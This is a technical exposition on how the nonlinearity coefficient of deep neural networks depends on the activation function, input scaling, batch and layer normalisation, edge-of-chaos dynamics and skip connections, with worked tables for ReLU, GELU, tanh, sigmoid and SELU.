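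GELU has a lower factor than ReLU even though a straight line fits it slightly worse, so linear error and the factor can rank functions differently. Both functions are the sum of the line $s/2$ and a valley-shaped remainder. ReLU's remainder is $|s|/2$, which has a sharp corner at the bottom, while GELU's is rounded and close to a parabola, which has the lowest possible $N^2$ of 2. Rounding the corner removes fine detail without making the function straighter overall. Over 48 layers, the predicted total is 770 for GELU and nearly 10,000 for ReLU.

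### Stretching the inputs

All these factors assume inputs with standard deviation 1. If the standard deviation is $\lambda$, the squared factor becomes

$$F(\lambda)^2=\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\lambda s)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}\,\phi(\lambda s)}.$$

The results differ greatly between functions:

| Standard deviation of the inputs | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 1.002 | 1.017 | 1.085 | 1.362 | 1.771 |
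| SELU | 1.019 | 1.035 | 1.071 | 1.131 | 1.166 |
| tanh | 1.017 | 1.085 | 1.270 | 1.771 | 2.402 |
| GELU | 1.085 | 1.148 | 1.194 | 1.214 | 1.215 |
| ReLU | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.211 |

ReLU has the same factor, 1.211, at every scale because doubling its input doubles its output. For large inputs, SELU and GELU resemble ReLU, so their factors also tend to 1.211. GELU's factor first rises slightly above that value because its slope exceeds 1 over a short range. For very small inputs, the smooth functions are nearly linear and their factors approach 1. SELU's factor levels off near 1.02 because SELU has a corner at zero, which remains at any scale.

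Stretching the inputs of tanh or the sigmoid pushes the curve towards a step. Most inputs land on the two flat ends, and the variance settles at that of the step. Only a fraction of the inputs proportional to $1/\lambda$ falls on the steep part, but the slope there, with respect to the standardised input, is proportional to $\lambda$. The mean squared slope therefore grows like $\lambda^2\times1/\lambda=\lambda$, and the factor grows like $\sqrt\lambda$, as Philipp noted. For tanh it is about $0.73\sqrt\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large. The bell curve narrows to a spike, and the even version of tanh narrows to a notch. Their variance also shrinks like $1/\lambda$, so their factor grows like $\lambda$.

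The ranking of activation functions therefore depends on the scale. Tanh has a much lower factor than ReLU at standard deviation 1, but a higher one at 2. Over 48 layers, this change in standard deviation raises the predicted total for tanh from about 50 to about 94,000. In networks with batch normalisation, the designer can make the change by starting the trainable scale at 2 instead of the usual 1.

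Philipp observed that scaling up the input data in two-layer sawtooth networks raised the coefficient, just as shortening the sawtooth's period does.

### Shifting the inputs

ReLU's factor does depend on the mean of its inputs. If they have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the probability of a positive input is $\Phi(\mu)$, which is also the mean squared slope, and the variance follows from the same kind of integral as before:

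| Mean of the inputs | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU's factor | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

When its inputs have a mean of 2, ReLU passes almost all of them unchanged and is nearly linear. When the mean is −2, it returns zero for almost 98% of the inputs and a small positive number for the rest. The output variance is then so small that the factor reaches 2, although the mean squared slope is only 0.023. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change ReLU's factor, so in general the factor depends on the mean of the inputs divided by their standard deviation.

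Even small input shifts compound over many layers. In their larger study, Philipp and Carbonell shifted the inputs of some activation functions by 0.2 in either direction and scaled others by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2. For a 49-layer network with batch normalisation, the product rule predicts a coefficient of about 1,800 if every ReLU receives inputs with mean 0.2, and about 65,000 if the mean is −0.2.

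Shifting the inputs can also lower the factor of a function that rises and falls. When the inputs have mean 1, most of them are on one side of the bell curve's peak, and the curve's factor drops from 1.577 to 1.290.

A figure such as 1.085 for tanh therefore applies only to the inputs tanh receives from batch normalisation at the start of training, when the trainable scale is 1 and the trainable shift is 0.

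### The sigmoid and vanishing gradients

The sigmoid has the lowest factor in the table, which may seem odd because it has a poor reputation in deep networks for vanishing gradients. During training, the network passes information about errors back from the output, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so with weights of variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, 48 sigmoid layers shrink a typical gradient by a factor of at least $4^{48}$, or about $10^{29}$.

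Hoedt, Hochreiter and Klambauer, in *Characterising activation functions by their backward dynamics around forward fixed points*, compared activation functions in networks without normalisation. They tracked the average size of the error signal as it passed back through the layers. It vanished with the sigmoid, stayed almost the same with SELU, and stayed exactly the same with ReLU when the weights had variance $2/n$. By this measure, ReLU preserves gradients very well and the sigmoid badly, although their factors suggest the opposite.

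The two rankings differ because gradients depend on how steep a function is, while the factor depends on how much its steepness varies. A straight line of slope 0.2 shrinks gradients fivefold per layer, but it shrinks the differences between inputs just as much and isn't nonlinear. The sigmoid behaves much like this line. On standard Gaussian inputs, it multiplies small displacements by 0.2117 on average (root mean square) and the spread of the data by 0.2083, a ratio of 1.017.

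In a sigmoid network, batch normalisation restores the spread after each layer by multiplying the signal by about 4.8, which enlarges the displacements too. The gradients then grow by about 1.7% per layer towards the input instead of vanishing. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found that gradients explode in wide random networks with batch normalisation whatever the nonlinear activation function, and that nearly linear activation functions reduce the explosion without eliminating it. The sigmoid is a good example because it is nearly linear on standardised inputs.

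A sigmoid can have both small slopes and high nonlinearity when it saturates, meaning that most of its inputs lie on the flat ends of the curve. With inputs of standard deviation 10, its mean squared slope falls from 0.045 to 0.0066, while its factor rises from 1.017 to 1.771. Gradients then vanish for most inputs, but the output is extremely sensitive to the few inputs near the centre, relative to the distance between the two output levels.

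### Recent comparisons

Recent work classifies activation functions in random wide networks by several other properties. Mali, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Signatures of Activation Functions*, describe each function by nine numbers and apply the scheme to eight functions, including ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and GELU. Three of the nine are the mean output $m_1$, the mean squared output $m_2$ and the root of the mean squared slope $g_2$, all for Gaussian inputs of a chosen standard deviation $\lambda$. These are enough to compute the factor at any scale:

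$$F(\lambda)^2=\frac{\lambda^2 g_2^2}{m_2-m_1^2}.$$

Mali and colleagues use the numbers mainly to study whether signals stay stable from layer to layer, so they keep the steepness and the spread separate, whereas the factor depends only on their ratio. Some of their other numbers don't depend on the input distribution, such as the curve's slope far from zero and the total amount by which the slope rises and falls. For tanh, this total stays at 2 however far we stretch the inputs, even as the factor changes from 1.017 to 2.402.

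Holzmüller and Schölpple classify activation functions by their smoothness at zero, which for most common functions determines what kinds of functions the infinitely wide network can represent. ReLU and SELU fall in the same class because both are continuous but have a jump in slope at zero. GELU, tanh and the sigmoid fall in another because they are smooth everywhere. SELU's factor, however, is far from ReLU's and lies between those of the sigmoid and tanh, while GELU's lies about halfway between those of tanh and ReLU. A corner of any size makes a function non-smooth, but the factor depends on how large the corner is compared with the rest of the curve.

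*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) compares how ReLU, a ReLU shifted down to have mean zero, and $\tanh(4s)$ affect the correlation between two inputs. Multiplying the input by 4 raises the factor for tanh from 1.085 to 1.62, which makes its effect easier to see. Repeated layers of ReLU make different inputs more and more alike, while repeated layers of the centred ReLU or tanh usually make them less correlated. Both versions of ReLU have a factor of 1.211, so the difference between their outcomes comes entirely from the constant that centring removes.

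## When the growth is exponential and when it is not

Batch normalisation keeps the per-layer factor fixed by giving every activation function standard Gaussian inputs. Without it, the mean and variance of a neuron's inputs can drift from layer to layer, and the factor changes with them. The nonlinearity coefficient may then grow exponentially, grow slowly or level off, depending on the activation function and the size of the weights.

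### Order, chaos and the edge between them

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied wide plain networks with random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the width. They also added a random constant of variance $\sigma_b^2$ to each pre-activation. For a single input, the average squared pre-activation $q$ changes from one layer to the next according to

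$$q_{l+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,s)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $s$ is standard Gaussian. With tanh, $q$ often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers. From then on, a single correlation map describes every layer, and its slope at correlation 1 is

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,s)^2\big].$$

Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by $\chi$. If $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where nearby inputs move together until the network represents all inputs almost identically. If $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a limit $c^*$ below 1. The boundary between the phases, $\chi=1$, is called the edge of chaos.

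For tanh with a fixed $\sigma_b$, small weights give the ordered phase. Larger weights make the network chaotic, and $c^*$ then falls from 1 towards 0 as the weights grow further. Simulations by Poole and colleagues with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched these predictions. The correlations took about 20 layers to settle, much longer than $q$ did.

The phases translate directly into statements about the nonlinearity coefficient. Let $c_N$ be the correlation that two initially uncorrelated inputs have reached after $N$ activation functions. If $q$ stays constant, the formula for the coefficient in terms of the correlation map becomes

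$$\mathrm{NLC}^2=\frac{\chi^N}{1-c_N}.$$

In the chaotic phase, the denominator settles at $1-c^*$ and the coefficient grows by a factor of $\sqrt\chi$ per layer. In the ordered phase, the numerator shrinks exponentially, but the denominator shrinks at the same rate, so the coefficient levels off. Neuron bias, a typical neuron's mean over the data divided by its standard deviation, grows exponentially there instead. It equals $\sqrt{c_N/(1-c_N)}$, which goes to infinity as $c_N$ approaches 1. At the edge of chaos, neither quantity grows exponentially.

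Philipp preferred to describe networks by these two quantities, and argued that order is not the opposite of chaos. For example, a network built from $\phi(s)=s+1$ is linear apart from an added constant, so its coefficient is exactly 1 at any depth. Yet with weights that keep $q$ at 1, $\chi$ is ½, which puts the network deep in the ordered phase. After ten layers, a typical neuron's mean is 32 times its standard deviation.

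### Four functions without normalisation

The phase depends on the activation function as well as on the weights. The following calculations are for infinitely wide plain networks without added constants. The weight variance is set to keep the average squared pre-activation at 1, and the inputs start uncorrelated. The last column gives the predicted coefficient with batch normalisation for comparison.

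| Activation function | Weight variance times width | Slope $\chi$ | Limiting correlation | Coefficient after 48 activation functions | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 3.41 | 0.153 | 1 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8.8 | 9,793 |
| GELU | 2.35 | 1.072 | 0.76 | 11 | 770 |
| tanh | 2.54 | 1.178 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The sigmoid network is in the ordered phase. Its coefficient hardly rises after the first layer, but its neuron bias grows by a factor of about 2.6 per layer and reaches roughly 12,000 after ten layers. Joudaki and Hofmann pointed out that beyond a certain depth, such a network's representations of any two inputs become numerically indistinguishable. Single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits, so the sigmoid network reaches that depth after roughly 18 layers.

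GELU is slightly inside the chaotic phase. Its coefficient grows exponentially, but at a rate of $\sqrt{1.072}$, or about 1.035 per layer, instead of 1.148. The GELU figures assume that every input keeps its length exactly. In practice, small errors in length would grow, but a normalisation step that resets each input's average square before the activation function would prevent this without changing the table.

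Tanh has the same coefficient with and without batch normalisation, because it is an odd function, so its outputs already average to zero, and weights of this size keep the variance at 1. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require batch normalisation. But batch normalisation does change the total for the other three functions, and for ReLU it does so by a factor of more than a thousand.

### The plain ReLU network

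Weights of variance $2/n$ keep both the signal and the gradients at a steady size in a plain ReLU network. They also put it exactly at the edge of chaos, since half of all inputs pass with slope 1 and $\chi=2\times\tfrac12=1$. The squared coefficient is therefore $1/(1-c_N)$, and we only need to follow the correlation of two initially uncorrelated inputs through the map

$$C(c)=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+(\pi-\arccos c)\,c}{\pi}.$$

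| Activation functions applied | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.736 | 0.871 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Factor of the latest layer | 1.211 | 1.160 | 1.099 | 1.063 | 1.037 | 1.018 |
| Coefficient | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.95 | 2.79 | 4.40 | 8.8 |
| Coefficient at a fixed factor of 1.211 | 1.21 | 1.47 | 2.60 | 6.78 | 46 | 9,793 |

The layers' factors still multiply. Philipp's general product rule gives each layer a factor that depends on the variance of its inputs and on how correlated they are, and for ReLU only the correlation matters:

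$$F(c)^2=\frac{1-c}{1-C(c)}.$$

This equals 1.467 at $c=0$ and falls towards 1 as $c$ rises. It falls because, when all inputs are highly correlated, each neuron's pre-activation varies only slightly around its own mean. After 48 activation functions, a typical mean is almost nine standard deviations from zero, where ReLU has its corner. The corner is within two standard deviations of the mean in only about 18% of the neurons. Most of the others pass nearly everything unchanged or block nearly everything, so they contribute almost no nonlinearity.

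For large depths, we can work out the growth from the shape of the map near 1. If $\varepsilon=1-c$ is small, one layer changes it to

$$\varepsilon'\approx\varepsilon-\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,\varepsilon^{3/2}=\varepsilon\,(1-0.300\sqrt\varepsilon).$$

The coefficient is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon'}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\,(1+0.150\sqrt\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}+0.150.$$

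So each layer adds about 0.15 to the coefficient instead of multiplying it by 1.211. At this rate, a network would need tens of thousands of layers to reach the 7,376 that Philipp and Carbonell measured in 2018 in a 49-layer network with batch normalisation.

This calculation assumes infinite width. In a finite-width network, the coefficient varies with the random draw of the weights. Philipp and Carbonell tested plain ReLU networks of increasing depth and found that the coefficient rose while the size of the gradients stayed roughly stable. The spread of the outputs shrank, as the growing correlation implies. Error on new data also rose, even though the weights had the variance that preserves gradients.

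Because the slope is exactly 1, ReLU falls under the case of Joudaki and Hofmann's theorem in which the correlation approaches 1 only polynomially. They list the slope as 0.95 in a numerical table, which would make the approach exponentially fast.

Knowing that a network is at the edge of chaos doesn't help much in predicting its nonlinearity at a given depth, because the phases describe what happens as depth goes to infinity. A plain sawtooth network with weights of variance $1/n$ is at the edge because the slope of the sawtooth always has size 1. With standard Gaussian inputs and a period of 0.01, its coefficient is already about 690 after one activation function. The outputs are so small that most of the next layer's inputs fall on the central straight segment, and the second activation function multiplies the coefficient by only 1.14. This growth is far from exponential, but Philipp and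 Carbonell found that such networks already failed at depth 2 when the period was short.

### The plain tanh network

With weights of variance $1/n$ and no added constants, a tanh network is also at the edge of chaos, but for a different reason. Poole and colleagues showed that below this weight size the signal shrinks to zero, while above it $q$ settles at a positive value. Exactly at the boundary, the signal still shrinks, but slowly. The expansion of $\tanh^2$ near zero gives

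$$q_{l+1}=\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh^2(\sqrt{q_l}\,s)\big]\approx q_l-2q_l^2.$$

Each layer therefore raises $1/q$ by about 2, so $q$ is about $1/(2l)$ at layer $l$. By layer 48, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, a range where tanh is almost linear.

The outputs of tanh average to zero, so uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and the factor depends only on $q$. For small $q$, the mean squared slope is about $1-2q+7q^2$, and the output variance divided by $q$ is about $1-2q+\tfrac{17}{3}q^2$. The ratio is the squared factor:

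$$F^2\approx1+\tfrac43q^2\approx1+\frac{1}{3l^2}.$$

These factors approach 1 fast enough that their product stays bounded, because the sum of $1/l^2$ over all layers is finite. If $q$ starts at 1, the first four squared factors are 1.178, 1.061, 1.031 and 1.019. Multiplying all 48 and taking the square root gives a coefficient of 1.18, and even an infinitely deep network would stay below 1.2.

With batch normalisation, the predicted coefficient is 50. Batch normalisation rescales the shrunken signal to a variance of 1 before every activation function, so the signal reaches the curved part of each tanh. The larger weights, with variance $2.54/n$, have the same effect in a network without normalisation.

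Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, analysed networks with tanh, sine and similar activation functions, taking the width to infinity before the depth. At the point where the signal is about to vanish and $\chi=1$, the correlation between two outputs still depends on the correlation between their inputs, even at infinite depth. This requires an activation function with no curvature at zero, such as tanh or sine.

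Combette and colleagues also showed that the network's Jacobian shrinks as a power of depth at this point. For tanh, its squared size falls roughly as $1/l$, as does the spread of the outputs. Their ratio, which determines the coefficient, therefore stays bounded while both go to zero. The Jacobian's size alone would suggest that the network was losing information about its inputs, when it has only scaled everything down.

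With even smaller weights, the signal shrinks exponentially. Different inputs don't become perfectly correlated, even though the value of $\chi$ would put the network in the ordered phase, because tanh is so close to a straight line near zero that the correlations soon stop changing. The usual link between the ordered phase and growing neuron bias therefore holds only if $q^*$ is positive.

### Why centring restores exponential growth

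ReLU's correlation map starts at $C(0)=1/\pi$ because ReLU's outputs have a positive mean, which makes unrelated inputs look alike. Removing that mean moves the start of the map to zero, so the map passes through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The map is a power series with no negative coefficients, so it is convex (curves upwards) between 0 and 1. Unless the activation function is linear, the map therefore lies below the straight line between these points and is steeper than the line at $(1,1)$, where its slope must be greater than 1.

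If every layer also keeps the variance at 1, each one multiplies the squared coefficient by this slope. The fixed variance is essential. The plain tanh network with weights of variance $1/n$ has centred outputs in every layer, but its signal shrinks with depth, so each layer is closer to linear than the one before.

Centring removes the constant term, which is the only degree-zero term in the Hermite expansion. For ReLU, this term makes up $1/\pi$ of the average squared output, and removing it raises the average degree from exactly 1 to $1/(1-1/\pi) \approx 1.467$.

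The same change appears in Liang and Tran-Bach's branching process, which treats degrees as numbers of descendants. In a plain ReLU network, each individual has one child on average but, because of the constant term, has none with probability $1/\pi$, or about 32%. Every family is therefore certain to die out eventually. The probability that a family survives 48 generations is 1.3%, which is also the share $1-c_N$ of the signal that still distinguishes unrelated inputs. If we centre the function, no family dies out, and the average family size grows by a factor of 1.467 per generation.

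### The fixed-point theorem

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses the same map to show when a random network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent. The conjecture is that whenever a random circuit has a certain very rare property, there is a short explanation that a computer can check. The 2025 paper proposes random neural networks as test cases, so the networks must behave like random functions.

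The theorem covers wide networks that have no added constants and whose weights keep $q$ at 1, given inputs that are not multiples of each other. If the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under the standard Gaussian, the correlation between outputs falls to zero exponentially with depth, as in Joudaki and Hofmann's result. If the mean isn't zero, the correlation approaches a positive limit.

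The proof follows the map's position relative to the diagonal, the line where the correlation after a layer equals the correlation before it. For a function that is not just a line plus a constant, there are two cases:

- If $C'(1)\le1$, convexity keeps the map above the diagonal everywhere below 1. Each layer then raises the correlation, which climbs to 1.
- If $C'(1)>1$, the map is below the diagonal just to the left of 1. At 0 it is on or above the diagonal, so it must meet the diagonal at some $c^*$ between 0 (included) and 1. Convexity allows only one such point, and repeated layers bring every starting correlation between −1 and 1 to it.

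The limit is 0 exactly when $C(0)=0$, meaning the activation function has mean zero. The map's slope at 0 is then below 1, so the correlation shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer.

The theorem is about the correlation between different inputs, not the nonlinearity coefficient. But the coefficient also grows exponentially in these networks, because a centred nonlinear function has $C'(1)>1$. Centring is a stricter condition than $C'(1)>1$, which is all that exponential growth requires. GELU meets the growth condition but has a limiting correlation of 0.76.

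The theorem is also only approximate at finite width $n$. The leading errors are of order $1/n$, so for most activation functions the width would have to grow exponentially with depth to keep these errors smaller than the shrinking correlations.

### Ways to centre

Several common design choices differ in whether they remove the mean. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of inputs. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean over all the neurons in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalisation can come before or after the activation function, and Joudaki and Hofmann showed that its position determines whether it centres the correlation map.

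Layer normalisation placed before the activation function subtracts almost nothing, because the weights are random with mean zero and the pre-activations of a wide layer therefore average nearly zero for every input. ReLU's outputs still have a positive mean, so unrelated inputs become more correlated with each layer. If layer normalisation is placed after ReLU instead, it subtracts the mean of ReLU's outputs, which is 0.399 times the standard deviation of the pre-activations. This has the same effect as shifting ReLU down.

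Root-mean-square normalisation divides by the average size without subtracting anything, so it centres the map in neither position. For ReLU in the infinite-width limit, the results are:

| Network | Limiting correlation of unrelated inputs | Coefficient after 48 activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, weights of variance $2/n$ | 1 | 8.8 |
| Layer normalisation before ReLU | 1 | 8.8 |
| Root-mean-square normalisation before or after ReLU | 1 | 8.8 |
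| Layer normalisation after ReLU | 0 | 9,793 |
| ReLU shifted down by 0.399, weights of variance $2.93/n$ | 0 | 9,793 |
| Batch normalisation before ReLU | 0 | 9,793 |

Moving layer normalisation from one side of ReLU to the other therefore changes the coefficient by a factor of about a thousand. Batch normalisation centres the map even though it comes before ReLU, because the next layer's batch normalisation removes the effect of ReLU's positive mean from each neuron separately.

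A fixed shift is correct only while the pre-activations have a variance of 1, because ReLU's mean output grows with the size of its inputs. With weights of variance $2.93/n$, a layer of shifted ReLUs changes the average squared pre-activation from $q$ to $q+0.467(\sqrt q-1)^2$. A $q$ slightly below 1 therefore returns to 1, while a $q$ above 1 keeps growing, very slowly at first. Starting from 1.1, $q$ takes nearly 100 layers to reach 4. The shift works well over 48 layers, but a normalisation step is safer in deeper networks.

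### Exploding gradients under batch normalisation

The gradients also grow exponentially. With ReLU, batch normalisation and large batches, their size grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/(\pi-1)} \approx 1.21$ per layer. Yang and colleagues prove that gradients explode for every nonlinear activation function, but they assume that the inputs in a batch approach a symmetric state, in which all inputs have the same length and every pair has the same correlation.

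The result contradicts a conjecture by the inventors of batch normalisation that it might keep each layer's Jacobian from stretching or shrinking signals much. Better initial weights can't prevent the explosion, because the normalisation cancels the effect of their scale.

Yang and colleagues proved that batches reach the symmetric state when the activation function is linear, and observed the same in simulations with ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Fast-growing functions can break the symmetry through the same instability that makes the square and the odd square deviate from the product rule.

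For ReLU, deviations from the symmetric state shrink at two rates. Differences between the correlations of pairs fall to about 73% of their previous size at each layer when batches are large, while differences in length hardly shrink at all.

The explosion in the untrained network may not persist during training. Yang and colleagues found that a single training step made the gradients in different layers much more similar in size, unless the initial gradients were so large that the arithmetic failed. This was enough for shallower networks to train adequately, but very deep ones remained untrainable with the usual starting weights.

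### Does batch size explain the excess?

Because batch normalisation is itself slightly nonlinear, even a network with no activation functions becomes sensitive to small changes if it applies batch normalisation often enough. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by passing two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a deep linear network with batch normalisation. The two batches' representations became steadily less alike with depth.

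For batches of $B$ inputs in the symmetric state, the squared gradients of the linear network grow by $(B-2)/(B-3)$ per layer, which is the squared coefficient of batch normalisation itself. The formula for ReLU is longer, but it shows the same dependence on batch size:

| Inputs per batch | 4 | 16 | 250 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 2 | 1.077 | 1.004 | 1 |
| ReLU network | 3.08 | 1.59 | 1.473 | 1.467 |

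With 250 inputs per batch, the linear formula accounts for extra growth of only about 10% over 48 layers, but the totals measured in the 49-layer test were about 36% too high for the sigmoid and SELU. The formula would explain the whole excess only if the batches had contained about 80 inputs.

However, the formula assumes that the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and real data are not. The nonlinearity of the normalisation depends on the number of independent directions in which the inputs of a batch vary. If a batch of 250 inputs varies mainly in 80 directions, normalising it is about as nonlinear as normalising a batch of 80 independent inputs.

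Nearly linear activation functions preserve this uneven structure for longer. When two inputs are weakly correlated, a centred layer multiplies their correlation by the share of the function's variance that a straight line captures. That share is 98.4% for the sigmoid, 97.1% for SELU, 93% for tanh and 73% for ReLU. Nearly half of a small initial correlation therefore remains after 48 sigmoid layers, while less than 5% remains after ten ReLU layers. This is consistent with the measurements, which exceed the predictions by more for the sigmoid and SELU than for tanh.

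The results for Philipp and Carbonell's two-layer networks are consistent with this. The only activation function in these networks receives inputs that have passed through a single layer of weights, so the structure of the data is still intact. For the sigmoid and SELU, the squared coefficient was 2% to 3% above the prediction, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point from rounding. In the 49-layer networks, the average excess was only about 1.3% per layer, as we would expect if the structure gradually fades.

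This explanation is an inference, since finite width could also contribute. Measuring the same networks on independent Gaussian inputs would test it. If the structure of the data causes the excess, the excess should fall to about 10% over 48 layers on those inputs.

For ReLU, accounting for the finite batch size widens the gap between prediction and measurement. The finite-batch rate of 1.473 raises the predicted total to about 11,000, while the measured coefficient was 7,376. Whatever lowers the coefficient in real ReLU networks, such as differences in length between inputs, must therefore have a somewhat larger effect than the original comparison suggested.

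## Slowing the growth by design

With batch normalisation, 48 ReLU layers have a predicted coefficient of nearly 10,000. To lower it without removing layers, a designer has to make each layer more linear, for example by letting part of the signal bypass the activation function or by changing the function itself.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Residual networks, or ResNets, have a skip connection around every layer or every few layers.

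Liang and Tran-Bach worked out what this does to the correlation map. They took a centred activation function $\phi$, scaled so that its outputs have variance 1, and mixed its output with the layer's input:

$$\sqrt{r}\;x_j+\sqrt{1-r}\;\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big).$$

A share $r$ of the output's variance comes from the skip connection and the rest from the activation function. For two inputs with correlation $c$, the skip connection contributes $rc$ to the correlation of the outputs, and the activation function contributes $(1-r)\,C(c)$. The cross terms vanish because the activation function's outputs average to zero. The slope of the combined map at $c=1$ is the layer's squared factor:

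$$(1-r)\,m+r=1+(1-r)(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the squared factor of the activation function alone. The formula also fits the branching process, in which a skip connection gives each individual an extra chance of having exactly one child.

Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, had earlier used the Pythagorean theorem to explain why gradients grow more slowly in residual networks. The outputs of a residual block's two branches are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the squared sensitivity of the sum is a weighted average of the branches' squared sensitivities.

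For centred ReLU, $m$ is 1.467, which gives:

| Share bypassing the activation function, $r$ | Squared factor | Factor | Coefficient after 48 layers | Layers to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.467 | 1.211 | 9,793 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.233 | 1.111 | 154 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.047 | 1.023 | 3.0 | 30 |

With $r=0.9$, a ReLU layer is almost as linear as a sigmoid layer, which has a factor of 1.017.

Philipp derived a more general rule for any arrangement of skip connections. The network's squared coefficient is a weighted average over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of the squared factors along it, weighted by the share of the signal it carries. With $r=0.5$, a path through 48 layers passes through 24 activation functions on average. An ordinary stack of 24 ReLU layers has a coefficient of about 99, but the residual network reaches 154 because the more nonlinear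 paths dominate the average.

A fixed share $r$ only slows the exponential growth. With $r=0.9$, the coefficient is 3.0 after 48 layers but about 57,000 after 480. To keep the total bounded at any depth, the nonlinear share has to shrink as the network gets deeper. If $1-r=a/N$ in a network of $N$ layers, the squared coefficient is

$$\Big(1+\frac{a\,(m-1)}{N}\Big)^{N}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{a(m-1)}.$$

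For ReLU with $a=1$, the coefficient approaches 1.26 however many layers the network has. With $a=5$, it approaches 3.2.

Layers that are closer to linear also separate inputs more slowly. A centred ReLU layer multiplies a weak correlation between two inputs by 0.73. With $r=0.9$, the factor rises to 0.973, so the network needs about 11 times as many layers to reduce the correlation by the same amount. Liang and Tran-Bach related this to memorisation, which is easiest when the representations of different training examples are nearly uncorrelated. They suggested that residual networks are so deep because their layers are closer to linear, so the networks can tolerate more layers and also need more.

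### Where to put the normalisation

Practical residual networks usually just add the two branches, so the share $r$ depends on how large each branch is. These sizes depend on where the designer puts the normalisation, and Philipp compared two placements.

In the first, batch normalisation is inside the block that the skip connection bypasses. Each block normalises its input, applies the activation function and then a layer of weights. The skip connection carries the sum of all earlier outputs without normalising it. Since every block adds the same variance, this sum keeps growing, and each new block makes up a smaller share of the total. If the signal starts with the same variance as one block's output, block $k$ contributes a share of $1/(k+1)$, and its squared factor is

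$$1+\frac{m-1}{k+1}.$$

The second option is to normalise between blocks, before the signal splits into two branches. This resets the variance on the skip connection at every block, so the block's share stays constant with depth. If both branches have equal variance, $r=0.5$.

For ReLU, normalisation inside the blocks gives a coefficient of 2.2 after 48 blocks and 3.7 after 480, compared with 154 and more than $10^{21}$ for the other option. With normalisation inside the blocks, the coefficient grows roughly as the number of blocks to the power 0.23. This growth has no upper limit, and Philipp expected errors to rise eventually in these networks too, though only at enormous depths.

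Philipp's randomly generated fully connected designs followed the same order before training. Residual designs with normalisation only inside the blocks tended to have the lowest coefficients, followed by those with normalisation between blocks and then by designs without skip connections. Half of the residual designs had weakened skip connections, which probably made the differences smaller.

Leaving out normalisation creates a different problem, because the signal keeps growing. With ReLU, it grows exponentially from block to block. With tanh, the growing inputs spread onto the flat ends of the curve, which raises the factor and undoes part of the benefit of the skip connections.

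### Sensitivity over hundreds of layers

Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming infinite width. Labatie added a little random noise to the inputs and measured how much the network increased the noise relative to the signal. This normalised sensitivity differs from the nonlinearity coefficient only in that the noise is equally strong in every input direction instead of having the same covariance as the data.

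For ReLU networks with batch normalisation and no skip connections, Labatie split each layer's growth factor into a part due to the normalisation and a part due to ReLU. For a typical neuron, the second part is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2\,\mathbb{E}[z^+]\,\mathbb{E}[z^-]}},$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the normalised pre-activation. For a standard Gaussian, both averages are 0.399, and the result is the familiar 1.211.

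Labatie measured this growth in untrained convolutional networks with 200 layers, using CIFAR-10 images. The sensitivity grew exponentially, as expected, but at large depths most of the growth came from batch normalisation. At those depths the signal was concentrated in a few directions, so some neurons received little of it. Batch normalisation scales every neuron to the same variance, which amplifies these neurons along with their noise. The pre-activations also developed many extreme values, which reduced ReLU's contribution. The growth stayed exponential even where the Gaussian premise failed, but the per-layer factor of 1.21 no longer explained it.

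With skip connections and normalisation inside the blocks, Labatie proved that the sensitivity grows only as a power of depth. The growth factor of block $l$ lies between two expressions of the form $\sqrt{1+\eta/(l+1)}$, where the constant $\eta$ depends on what is inside the block. If each block contains $H$ layers with an average factor $F$, the sensitivity grows approximately as $l^{\tau}$, with

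$$\tau=\tfrac12\big(F^{2H}-1\big).$$

With $F=1.211$, the exponent is 0.23 for one layer per block, which matches Philipp's calculation, and 0.58 for two layers. It rises quickly with $H$ because growth inside a block is still exponential.

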